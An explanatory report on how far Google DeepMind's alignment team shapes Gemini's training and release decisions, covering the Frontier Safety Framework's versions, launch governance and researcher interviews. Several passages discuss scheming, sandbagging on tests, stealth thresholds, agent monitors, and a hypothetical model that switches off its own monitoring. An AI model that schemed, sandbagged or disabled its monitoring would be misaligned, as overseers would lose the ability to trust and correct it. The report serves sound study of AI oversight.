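# How much Google DeepMind's alignment researchers influence Gemini's training and launch decisions

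## The teams involved and how a Gemini model is made and released

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It trains Gemini, the family of large language models behind Google's chatbot app, parts of Google Search and a service that outside developers pay to use. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the app alone had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026. The laboratory also employs researchers who study how AI systems much more capable than today's could cause catastrophes, up to human extinction, and how to prevent that. Their main group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. This report examines how much these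 researchers affect the way Google trains Gemini and its decisions to release it.

ASAT gives advice and supplies tests for dangerous abilities, tools for monitoring models while they run, and some changes to training. Other teams run the training itself, and a Google DeepMind body called the Launch Review forum approves each release. ASAT's influence therefore depends on what those groups do with its work, which is mostly not public.

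### From pretraining to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of an enormous body of text and other data. The pretrained model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

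Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers collect example requests and responses they like, and adjust the weights so that the model imitates those responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a program that checks the answer. For tone or helpfulness, it often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer.

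During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and the public eventually uses one of them. The company adds out-of-model mitigations, which are safeguards that don't change the weights, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a system that detects abusive accounts. It can also give the model system instructions, which are text the model receives before the user's first message. After the model is approved, the company releases it through the app, the developer service and other channels.

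A safety researcher could intervene at almost any of these steps, but some are much more expensive to change than others. Changing the pretraining data affects everything downstream, but a pretraining run is so expensive that nobody repeats one to try out an idea. SFT is cheaper to change, by adding, removing or rewriting examples. In RL, the researcher can change what earns a high score or argue for leaving something unscored. The main example is the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, because a model rewarded for nice-looking reasoning may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

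Teams can test a model whenever there is a checkpoint. If they get a worrying result early, they still have time to change the training. A few days before launch, they can only rely on the filters, delay the launch, or accept the risk.

### Who does what

The Gemini post-training teams do SFT and RL to make the model better at its job. Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Engineer, Response Quality/Hermes* on one of these teams, with the stated mission of turning Gemini from a "one-shot" answer engine into a collaborative partner. The work covers reward modeling, new ways of evaluating long conversations, custom system instructions and getting the results into Google products. Safety comes up only in the company's standard paragraph about itself. The phrase "model alignment" appears in the advertisement, but in the loose industry sense of fitting a model to what users want, which is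 much narrower than ASAT's problem.

The Gemini Safety team handles safety training for current models. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) describes the team as "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of the latest Gemini models, and its methods reach the Gemini app, the cloud service and Search. Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) describes a role that connects this team with alignment research. The person hired will design and ship SFT and RL recipes, "own the path from research to production", and work with the AGI Safety team to bring alignment research into practical training. So a training idea from ASAT normally needs a partner on the production side before it reaches Gemini. The job also includes making models that stay safe when they act as agents, carrying out long tasks with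 tools and code, which brings Gemini Safety's work close to ASAT's.

A Frontier Safety Mitigation team has a narrower job. DeepMind said in a job advertisement that the team makes launches less risky by using safeguards inside and outside the model to defend against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful manipulation.

The AI Responsibility team is another separate group, though it is easy to confuse with ASAT. It has roughly 90 people, and in August 2026 Google decided to move it out of Google DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. It is the "AI safety team" in headlines such as DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how chatbots affect their users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's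 *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

Product teams build on the finished models. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff, Pichai announced that all of Google's work on building models would be done in Google DeepMind, with single points of access for the product divisions. The separation between model developers and product teams is less clear for the Gemini app, because since August 2026 one executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has overseen the app, Gemini model development and frontier research.

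ASAT's structure has changed over time. In August 2024 its leaders were Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as executive sponsor. It then had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. By its own figures, it had grown 39% in 2023 and another 37% so far in 2024, and had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. Dragan's wider organization also included Gemini Safety, and a member of ASAT said at the time that there was no sharp line between the two teams' work.

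*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) says that Shah led the team by then, but gives no updated headcount. Its companion post, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), sorts the team's research into seven areas. Most of them relate to different stages of a Gemini release, but a couple have little to do with one.

| Area of ASAT's work | What its members do | Nearest contact with Gemini |
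|---|---|---|
| Deep alignment | Look for changes to training that improve Gemini's alignment and should carry over to later models | Post-training, jointly with Gemini teams |
| Agent control and monitorability | Build monitors for AI agents; study how to keep a model's reasoning readable | Agents that Google runs internally; choices about RL |
| Language model interpretability | Study a model's internal activity; investigate suspicious behavior | Misuse detectors in production |
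| Alignment evaluations | Test whether a model would sabotage or scheme | Tests on checkpoints and deployed models |
| Frontier safety | Assess severe risks with partner teams | Risk reports on new models |
| Amplified oversight | Develop ways for weaker overseers to give good feedback to stronger AI, such as having two AIs debate | Mostly future training |
| Causal alignment | Work out what experiments can reveal about an agent's goals and beliefs | Mostly theory so far |

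The central document for frontier safety at Google is the Frontier Safety Framework, a protocol for assessing and reducing severe risks from the company's most capable models. ASAT did much of the relevant work when Google first published the framework in 2024. Shah and Farquhar now say that many teams across Google share the work and that ASAT contributes to safeguards "though less centrally". *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory of AI safety research, groups the work by function and lists risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control separately. Crediting "the safety team" at Google DeepMind is therefore probably ambiguous.

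### Four routes of influence

ASAT could make a difference to a Gemini release in four ways.

1. It can change the weights, by getting a new dataset, filter or reward into training.
2. It can change the safeguards around the model, such as the detectors that look for harmful requests.
3. It can measure a risk and report it to the people who decide.
4. It can recommend that Google delay a launch.

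Changing the weights has the widest effect, because every product built on the model inherits the change. It is also the route ASAT shares with the most other teams. The post-training teams are adjusting the same weights to improve code and conversation and to reduce pointless refusals, and a safety change that significantly sets back any of these goals will meet resistance. Deep alignment is the area that uses this route. Shah and Farquhar describe its method as picking projects likely to generalize to future systems, then working closely with Gemini teams to get them adopted.

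Safeguards around the model avoid that contest because they don't require retraining. They do take computing time and engineering work, and they block some legitimate requests by mistake. They also cover only the places where someone installs them. ASAT's monitors for agents, for example, watch systems that Google uses internally, so they may matter a great deal for safety inside the company without changing the model that the public gets.

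A measurement changes a release only if someone acts on it, and ASAT has thought about how to make that more likely. Shah and Farquhar favor putting rough numbers on hard-to-define ideas, because people can then easily make decisions that used to require an expert in the room. For example, ASAT members and the research group Epoch developed an index of overall AI capability, which helps identify the models most in need of assessment. If this works, ASAT can influence decisions in meetings that none of its members attend, though that influence is harder to trace.

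Recommending a delay is the route to influence most people have in mind, and the one where ASAT has the least power of its own. Its role here is advisory. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a July advertisement for jobs in London, includes the sentence "We advise executive leadership on safety" and names the Frontier Safety Framework as a channel for that advice. Google's August 2026 advertisement under the same title, for jobs in the United States, omits both references to advising executives, though most of the other wording is the same. That may be ordinary editing, and a job advertisement is weak evidence about who gets to speak to whom. Staff can also escalate an objection to more senior people.

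Farquhar and Shah tell applicants that the team prefers "knowledge over advocacy". They see their job mainly as producing evidence that settles factual disagreements and techniques that improve execution, though they grant that advocacy is sometimes important. A team that selects recruits for this outlook will presumably rely on the first three routes and use the fourth sparingly.

### What counts as influence

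In this report, a team has influence if its work changes the outcome. Suppose an ASAT researcher finds that a batch of training examples teaches Gemini to flatter its users, and the post-training team drops the batch. ASAT contributed to that decision. But if Gemini Safety would have caught the same batch a week later, the released model would have been the same without ASAT's work, so ASAT did not influence it.

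Outsiders almost never see that alternative. Shah and Farquhar say most of ASAT's work on safeguards is unpublished. Google DeepMind as a whole seldom publishes its practical safety work, much of which is operational and doesn't suit papers. Even full publication would leave gaps. From outside, a launch delayed three weeks for safety reasons looks the same as one delayed by late code. A team that expects a hard test may fix its model beforehand, so the report shows only a pass even though the test changed the outcome. Sometimes a careful evaluation finds nothing alarming and doesn't change the launch, but was still worth doing.

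Farquhar and Shah, both insiders, think it plausible that much of their recent research would not have been done if ASAT had not done it. They are well placed to judge that, but their claim doesn't establish whether the research changed any Gemini model.

### ASAT's move toward production

For a long time ASAT deliberately avoided working on Gemini's current priorities because, Shah and Farquhar explain, these "consumed a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks". It worked instead on conceptual approaches that its members hoped would still hold for superhuman AI. In 2024 a member of the team guessed that concentrating only on practical safety methods would make its research progress about ten times slower. The same person thought such work had some value as a source of feedback and as practice for when ASAT would have to apply its own research, but did not want it to be the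 main activity while models were still fairly weak. By early 2025 Shah was steering people toward research that Google DeepMind would clearly want to adopt at some point, though not necessarily soon.

In July 2026 he and Farquhar wrote that the field was "fully in the midgame" and that the team now focused more on getting its work into production. They give three reasons. First, future systems that could greatly speed up AI research will probably be similar enough to current models that progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. Second, early choices may persist, so how developers treat today's models could affect how easy later ones are to align. Their example is the readability of a model's reasoning. Third, if timelines are short, a Gemini model of the near future may itself do the research that produces its successors, so that particular model would need to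 be aligned.

The argument rests mainly on the first reason, which assumes that future models will resemble today's. That reason would be much weaker if the next generation of models reasoned in internal numbers that nobody can read instead of in text. Shah and Farquhar take that possibility seriously enough that their interpretability researchers are preparing for it. The third reason holds up better because it doesn't require today's lessons to transfer very far.

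The change of course is partial. In the same month, Farquhar and Shah were still telling applicants that ASAT differs from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI because it focuses on much more capable future systems. They argued that much of the work on current systems won't generalize. The two posts are slightly at odds. Farquhar and Shah concede that this focus has probably made them late to useful opportunities with present models, such as work inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects one of the many characters a pretrained model can imitate. They expect a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementation, mainly through deep alignment and control.

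If ASAT had little effect on how earlier Gemini models were trained, that is partly because it hardly tried to have one. Its limited effect is therefore weak evidence about whether Google would have listened if it had tried.

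## The written rules for approving a Gemini launch

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a February review of the company's work on responsible AI. That sentence in the report is the clearest public statement about who approves a Gemini model. Apps and features that use the models go through separate reviews.

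Google doesn't say who sits on the forum, how it reaches a decision or what evidence it has to see. Someone from ASAT might be a member, or the forum might only see a brief summary of ASAT's findings presented by someone else.

The same passage describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council gives management and the board "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including priorities for technical safety. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the council approves or blocks particular models.

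### The older councils

Google DeepMind has, or had, two older councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council judges research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from powerful future systems. In an April post about preparing for AGI, Google DeepMind (2025) said the council analyzes those risks and recommends safety measures.

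For seven months, both councils also had a written role in approvals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0 of the protocol for severe risks, named them along with Google's Trust & Compliance Council. When a model's test results set off an alert, "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" these three would review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The wording allowed Google to send a plan to only one of them, or to some other body. Still, Legg was ASAT's executive sponsor in 2024, so the text gave someone close to the team a place in the process. Version 3.0 removed all three names, and version 3.1 did not restore them.

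The councils may well have continued anyway. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated web page that was online in March 2026, describes both in the present tense. It's harder to guess what happened to them after August 2026, when Demis Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, as he and Pichai announced. Google also moved the AI Responsibility team out of the lab that month, which could easily affect a council co-chaired by the vice president for responsibility.

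### The framework, step by step

The detailed rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which dates from April and was still the latest on Google DeepMind's own list in July. They revolve around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has set CCLs for:

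- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations
- speeding up AI research substantially, or automating it

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but less than severe. Of the two so far, one covers the kinds of weapons just listed. The other, which is closest to ASAT's subject, covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

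The process has five steps. In the first, risk identification, staff work out how a model could plausibly cause serious harm and define specific scenarios and thresholds for those harms.

The second step, inherent risk assessment, estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The main evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which are tests of dangerous abilities. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined user would give it, because a model tested without them may seem weaker than it is. Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

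This margin lets Google rely on tests of earlier versions. Shah defended the approach in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He argued that AI abilities grow smoothly enough for a recent test plus a safety buffer to cover the next model. He also argued that tying every test to a launch date encourages people to make the tests quick. He made an exception for a model's inclination to do bad things, which small changes in post-training can shift a lot. A safety argument that depends on the model behaving well therefore needs new tests before release.

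Mitigation is the third step. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyzes how close the model is to the CCL, with help from internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually combines security measures, which protect the weights from theft or tampering, with deployment measures such as safety training, monitoring and account bans.

The next step is the residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. If the model has reached a CCL, the rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that Google has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.

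The last step is risk acceptance. If a model is below every threshold, the framework automatically treats its risk as acceptable. If it has reached a misuse threshold, Google may release it outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For models that reach the thresholds on AI research and stealth, Google also needs this approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Google can keep training a model without any of these deployment safeguards, but it must adequately secure the weights.

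The automatic pass gives a lot of power to whoever writes the thresholds and runs the tests, because a model that stays below the thresholds never needs a risk decision under the framework. ASAT's members clearly helped draft the framework. Google credited Shah, Farquhar and Orr among the eight people who developed version 1.0, and Shah among the five who developed version 2.0. It listed Dragan and Dafoe among the leaders of both efforts. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 carry no credits. Drafting the rules is probably ASAT's best documented influence on launches, although the drafters had to write rules the rest of the company would accept.

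### Who the "governance function" is

Section 4 of version 3.1 names no council, forum, team or job title, although it is the natural place to explain who makes the final decision. In its three sentences, Google DeepMind states that it has a well-established governance structure, with responsibilities clearly allocated "across all levels of the organization", and that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The glossary has no entry for "governance function".

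ASAT therefore has no stated power to approve, block or delay a release. The text also doesn't guarantee that ASAT's findings reach the people who decide. The governance function is most likely the Launch Review forum, but Google hasn't said so in either document.

A member of the research organization GovAI wrote a generally favorable review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but complained that the framework doesn't make clear who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Shah has answered a small part of this by saying that his team's role is advisory.

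### An example: a cyber alert

Suppose engineers finish post-training a new Gemini model in March and hope to release it in April. Researchers test it on simulated cyberattacks, and it crosses the alert threshold. A model reaches the relevant CCL if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody has shown yet that this model is that capable, and the alert only means that researchers should investigate further.

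The researchers now estimate how far the model is from the CCL. They might bring in outside security specialists, or find that the model failed several tasks only because a tool was badly configured. If they conclude that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the response plan may simply change the alert threshold. If they conclude that the model has reached the CCL, the company has to build safeguards and justify them. The launch team could have weeks of extra work, or avoid it, depending on the researchers' technical judgment. Version 2.0 required a corporate body to approve the response plan, but version 3.1 does not.

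Suppose the researchers find that the model has reached the CCL. Engineers train it to refuse certain requests, add a detector for suspicious activity and limit some features to verified security professionals. Testers then try to get around these safeguards and still get useful help with an attack in, say, 2 of every 100 attempts. The researchers can report that rate, estimate how much it would help a real attacker and base the safety case on it.

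The governance function, not the researchers, decides whether a failure rate of 2 in 100 is acceptable, and Google has not published a threshold for it to apply. It can also consider who will get access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. A researcher who disagrees with the decision can escalate the matter, but the framework doesn't require the launch to wait until the objection is resolved.

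### Room for judgment

The exception for low-risk releases seems the most reasonable, since outside testers need early access to find problems before the public does. Google may skip the full capability assessment when it gives a model to, for example, a small number of trusted testers, but only if the governance function first finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. However, the framework doesn't limit the number of testers, so Google can decide how narrow the exception is.

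The provision about rival models could matter much more. When Google DeepMind judges the residual risk of misuse, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If a competitor's model is just as capable and easier to abuse, Google can reason that releasing its own adds little danger, because an attacker whom Gemini refuses would use the competitor's model instead.

This argument is fair for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. It also weakens the position of Google's own researchers, who could show convincingly that Gemini's safeguards are poor and still see the model approved because another company's are worse. Google doesn't list this factor for the deployment safeguards that address misalignment, which makes sense because a scheming model inside Google is just as dangerous when a rival has one too.

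Google also recommends a security level for each CCL, but it can accept a lower one if the model is protected as well as others protect similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Finally, proportionality applies to all the rules. Google wants safeguards to be in proportion to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A sensible rule would be hard to write without such a clause, because nobody has a reliable formula for converting test scores into expected harm. But the clause also allows Google to weigh a launch's commercial value alongside its danger, and it doesn't specify how much either should count.

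This discretion makes ASAT's influence depend more on persuasion than it would under a rule that bound executives to the team's test results. A persuasive researcher can win safeguards that the text doesn't strictly require, but good evidence can be overruled if the researcher presenting it isn't persuasive.

### From version 1.0 to 3.1

The table compares the current rules with the three earlier sets, which are versions 1.0 (2024), 2.0 (described above) and 3.0 (2025) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

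| Version | When Google tests | What holds back a release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | If safeguards aren't ready, Google "would" pause deployment or development, or add other protocols | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after exceptional jumps in ability | The response plan "may" include a pause; no general release at a misuse CCL before the safety case passes review | Three councils, as examples, for response plans; an unnamed corporate body for safety cases |
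| 3.0, September 2025 | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and after material gains in later versions | No mention of a pause; no external release at a misuse or AI research CCL before the safety case passes review | "Appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but a later version needs a full assessment only if its gains could also undermine the earlier safety justification | No mention of a pause; no external release at a threshold before the residual risk passes review | "Appropriate governance function" |

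Effective compute, in the first row, combines computing power, data, model size and better algorithms into one measure of progress.

The language about pausing got weaker and then disappeared. This may make little practical difference to releases, because a company that can't release a model until somebody approves it has in effect paused the release. But requiring approval for release doesn't pause development. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both raised the possibility of stopping further training until safeguards caught up, and neither later version does.

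Other changes tightened the rules. Version 2.0 required a review of the safety case only before general availability, which left out limited releases. Version 3.0 extended the review to external deployment and to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research CCLs. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

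The most important change for ASAT was in how Google handled misalignment. Version 1.0 left it for future work. Version 2.0 added an exploratory section on "deceptive alignment", the risk of AI systems deliberately undermining human control, and suggested automated monitoring of a model's reasoning. Version 3.0 described its misalignment thresholds as illustrative and attached no acceptance criteria to them. Only version 3.1 has explicit criteria. A model that reaches the stealth and situational awareness TCL now needs periodic assessments of misalignment risk, and Google must judge that risk acceptable before external or high-risk internal use. So for the framework's first two years, its firmest release rules concerned misuse and AI research, and its treatment of misalignment, the risk ASAT mainly exists to study, was much weaker.

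The new threshold is still vague. The GovAI reviewer calls it arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but points out that Google doesn't explain which tests would show that a model had reached it. ASAT's evaluation researchers are the most likely people to choose those tests.

### Does the framework bind Google?

The argument about this began within days of version 1.0. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, observed that the document "uses the word 'aim' a lot and the word 'commit' never". He thought the testing plans were reasonable but objected that no particular test result obliged Google to adopt any particular safeguard, so there was hardly anything precise enough to commit to. He had also heard that the safety team had better and more detailed plans, and he hoped that the team was still polishing them and that leadership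 hadn't forced it to weaken them. That is hearsay, but published rules show only what the whole company would agree to, and researchers may have asked for more.

Google DeepMind staff replied in the comments that they preferred to try the framework before promising anything, because the science was young. They were already running dangerous-capability tests without having formally committed to them.

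Shah gave a fuller reply in the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin, the host, recorded in December 2025. He thinks of a commitment as a company binding itself in advance, and he has two objections. The first is that good practice changes. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to add more alignment research to pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with that research. Many would now rather filter it out. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a bad policy.

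His second objection is that such promises don't bind companies anyway. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to Google's framework, used the word "commit" freely, and later versions removed much of that language. He said Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and publishes only what it expects to keep doing, so he trusts its statements on this subject more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. To check on companies, he would prefer outside auditors with real access, or a detailed public scorecard of what each company does. His favorite scorecard is AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman runs.

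Shah is probably right that a blog post can't stop a company from changing its mind. His case for Google's wording is weaker, because a promise that requires very little is easy to keep. Google also revised its cautious text, changing "would" to "may" in the sentence about pausing and then deleting the sentence, all within sixteen months. Shah helped write the first two versions, so he is partly defending his own work. The best support for his view would be a record of Google following its written rules when doing so was against its interests.

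Version 3.1 addresses Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the original by connecting thresholds to reviews and safeguards. But its section on disclosure still states an aim rather than a commitment. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aim[s] to share relevant information" with governments where that would help. The GovAI reviewer also found little outside accountability in version 3.1, which doesn't say when external experts would take part or what they would see.

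The law may make the framework more binding than its wording suggests. The reviewer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, and that Google apparently hasn't. If Google is using the framework to comply, regulators could take an interest in whether Google follows its own procedure.

### An outside review of a safety case

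A safety case is the part of the framework where research is supposed to inform a launch decision most directly. Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of it that used methods from industries such as aviation. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond an initial clarification and the company's chance to comment on a draft.

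The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two parts. First, a misaligned model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Second, tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so it can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

Barrett and colleagues read the safety case, the framework and the model card, and still couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. The safety case may instead have been exploratory research, which the rules of the time make quite plausible. Version 2.0 of the framework was in force when Google DeepMind published the model card in June 2025, and it discussed safety cases for deceptive alignment as something developers should produce "looking forward".

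The reviewers judged the document by the standard that a deployment decision would require and found it inadequate. It didn't define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to some researchers or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. Ordinary controls have failed even when nobody was hiding anything. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

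Those examples undermine the claim that ordinary oversight is enough to stop all but the stealthiest saboteurs, but they don't show that a scheming model could do the same repeatedly, or get away with it. The reviewers' point about the tests is harder to answer. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert-level stealth on Google DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. Google DeepMind also hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

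The reviewers also called the document unusually explicit about its assumptions, praised Google DeepMind for releasing the tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. If the safety case was only research, much of the criticism is that it fails at something it was never meant to do.

Under version 3.1, similar evidence could serve that purpose. Arguing that a model lacks stealth and situational awareness is now close to arguing that it falls below the tracked level for misalignment. If Google accepts that the model is below that level, the model needs no residual risk assessment for misalignment before release unless it has reached one of the AI research CCLs.

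## What the researchers say about their own influence

Google's written rules don't specify what happens when an alignment researcher thinks a Gemini model shouldn't launch. Rohin Shah, the head of ASAT, explained this in the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025 and published in 2026. The podcast's audience had most often asked whether ASAT has a hard veto over training or deploying a future AGI.

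Shah said that ASAT's role is advisory and that if Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision prevails. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she passes it one level up as a recommendation not to launch the model.

Dragan used to run safety, and by the time of the interview she was co-leading Gemini post-training. ASAT therefore had an ally who could get a problem fixed in training before anyone had to discuss a delay. But she was also the first person to judge an objection, while being partly responsible for getting the model finished. Shah described this route only in general terms. He didn't say what he would do if Dragan disagreed with him, or whether a recommendation not to launch had ever been raised through her.

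### Is a veto the wrong model?

Shah objected to the question because he thinks it assumes that ASAT and Google are adversaries, so that the team needs the power to force the right decision whatever everyone else thinks. He doesn't consider that a healthy way for a company to work. He sees his job as giving decision makers the information they need to make the right decision.

A good practical argument supports his view. A veto can only stop things, and ASAT mostly wants other teams to do things, such as add a dataset or install a monitor. A veto might also make engineers slower to show ASAT an early problem, because ASAT could cancel their launch.

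Good information is enough to change a decision when the people in charge would choose differently if they knew more. Suppose ASAT finds that a new checkpoint sometimes switches off its own monitoring while it writes code. No executive at Google wants that, and if the team finds it early, the fix may take a week. A clear report would probably be enough to persuade them to fix it.

Suppose ASAT estimates a 1 in 200 chance that the model will cause a serious incident inside the company, and the fix would take two months while a competitor ships. The executives might accept that estimate and launch anyway because they think the risk is worth taking. More evidence wouldn't change their decision, since they already agree about the facts. The model would be held back only if someone else had the power to do it or a rule required it automatically.

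Decisions are hardest when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for scheming. An adviser has to convince somebody that the model is dangerous, whereas if ASAT had a veto, the launch team would have to convince ASAT that the model was safe. When the tests can't settle the question, the outcome may depend on which side has to convince the other.

Shah also described a survey that Google DeepMind used to give its researchers about extinction risk and other safety topics, which asked what had shifted their views. He recalled that every answer, with perhaps one exception, was some improvement in what AI could do, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. These answers concern general attitudes, and a demonstration that Gemini had sabotaged something would presumably get more attention than an argument that it might. Still, they suggest that ASAT will find it hard to persuade colleagues about dangers that nobody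 has seen yet.

The advisory model also depends heavily on who makes the decisions. When Wiblin quoted the saying "personnel is policy", meaning that no written promise can replace wise and well-motivated people in charge, Shah mostly agreed but added that these people could be outside auditors. He had made a similar point years earlier in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), where he argued that knowing how to align AI isn't enough, because AI labs' management must also pick the right methods and know how to apply them.

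### Test results and launch dates

Shah says that before every release, Google tests whether the model will do things like help write a suicide note or incite violence, and that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". He gave no threshold and no example of a launch that this had stopped. If the practice is as he described, Google puts a bad enough score ahead of the schedule, and the researcher who reports it doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop the launch.

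These harms are unusually well suited to such a rule because everyone recognizes them, a test can detect them quickly, and a failure would embarrass Google within days of the launch. Scheming has none of these features. The tests Shah mentioned also sound like the Gemini Safety team's work, so ASAT probably doesn't run the strongest check he described.

ASAT does help to assess severe risks, but Shah said that its time is limited because Google wants to release a model as soon as possible after finishing it. His team can push back and ask for longer to run its evaluations, "but it's not an infinite amount", and he thought the tests could probably be better with more time. This is partly why he prefers to test earlier versions and leave a safety margin.

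He also thinks the public launch is often the wrong moment to worry about misalignment, because a misaligned model could more easily do damage inside Google, where it has permissions to use internal systems, than outside, where it has no access to its own weights. If he is right, a veto over public releases would do little to reduce the risk ASAT cares about most, and the team would need a say in how Google's own staff use a model, possibly months before customers see it.

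ASAT tries to foresee the problems that new AI abilities will bring, usually three months to five years ahead. Shah said that if Google weren't ready for one of these problems, the response might include slowing down, pausing development or talking to governments. ASAT could recommend any of these steps, but Pichai or someone close to him would have to carry them out.

### Why so few changes get into Gemini

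Shah explains that Google adopts safety ideas slowly because it has to produce a single set of weights and run it on a single serving stack, the software that delivers the model's responses. That one model has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and speak many languages. Shah guessed that there are about 100 such requirements, and they interact, so a change that makes the model safer can make it worse at something seemingly unrelated.

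If a proposed change had an independent 1% chance of noticeably harming each of 100 requirements, it would have only about a 37% chance of harming none of them. The real figures are unknown, but even a change that looks harmless needs a lot of checking, and the people who can check it are busy.

Shah told Wiblin that Google could do "many, many, many things" to improve safety, but only a few at any one time. He advises outsiders to think of the company as apathetic, because that predicts its behavior better than assuming it is hostile. A researcher who wants Google to adopt something, he said, should spell out exactly what to do and show why it won't hurt anything else. He doesn't think the company is really indifferent. He said DeepMind's founders cared about safety, and the lab was paying for an AGI safety team well before he joined, though nobody forced it to.

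That spending is evidence of concern, but a research team costs very little compared with delaying Gemini. Changes that improve coding or cut running costs have to pass the same 100 requirements, and many of them get into Gemini. The constraints explain why Google can make only a few changes at a time, but which ones it chooses depends on what the company values.

Shah described which kinds of work are easier or harder to adopt. Neel Nanda, who leads ASAT's interpretability research and reports to Shah, discussed some of the same topics in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025.

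| Proposed change | Difficulty | Reason | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new dataset for post-training | Fairly easy | Simple to try, though engineers will drop it if it makes the model worse elsewhere | Shah |
| A metric or an evaluation | Fairly easy | Leaves the model alone | Shah |
| A monitor that alerts a team | Fairly easy | Works while the model is running and needs no retraining | Shah |
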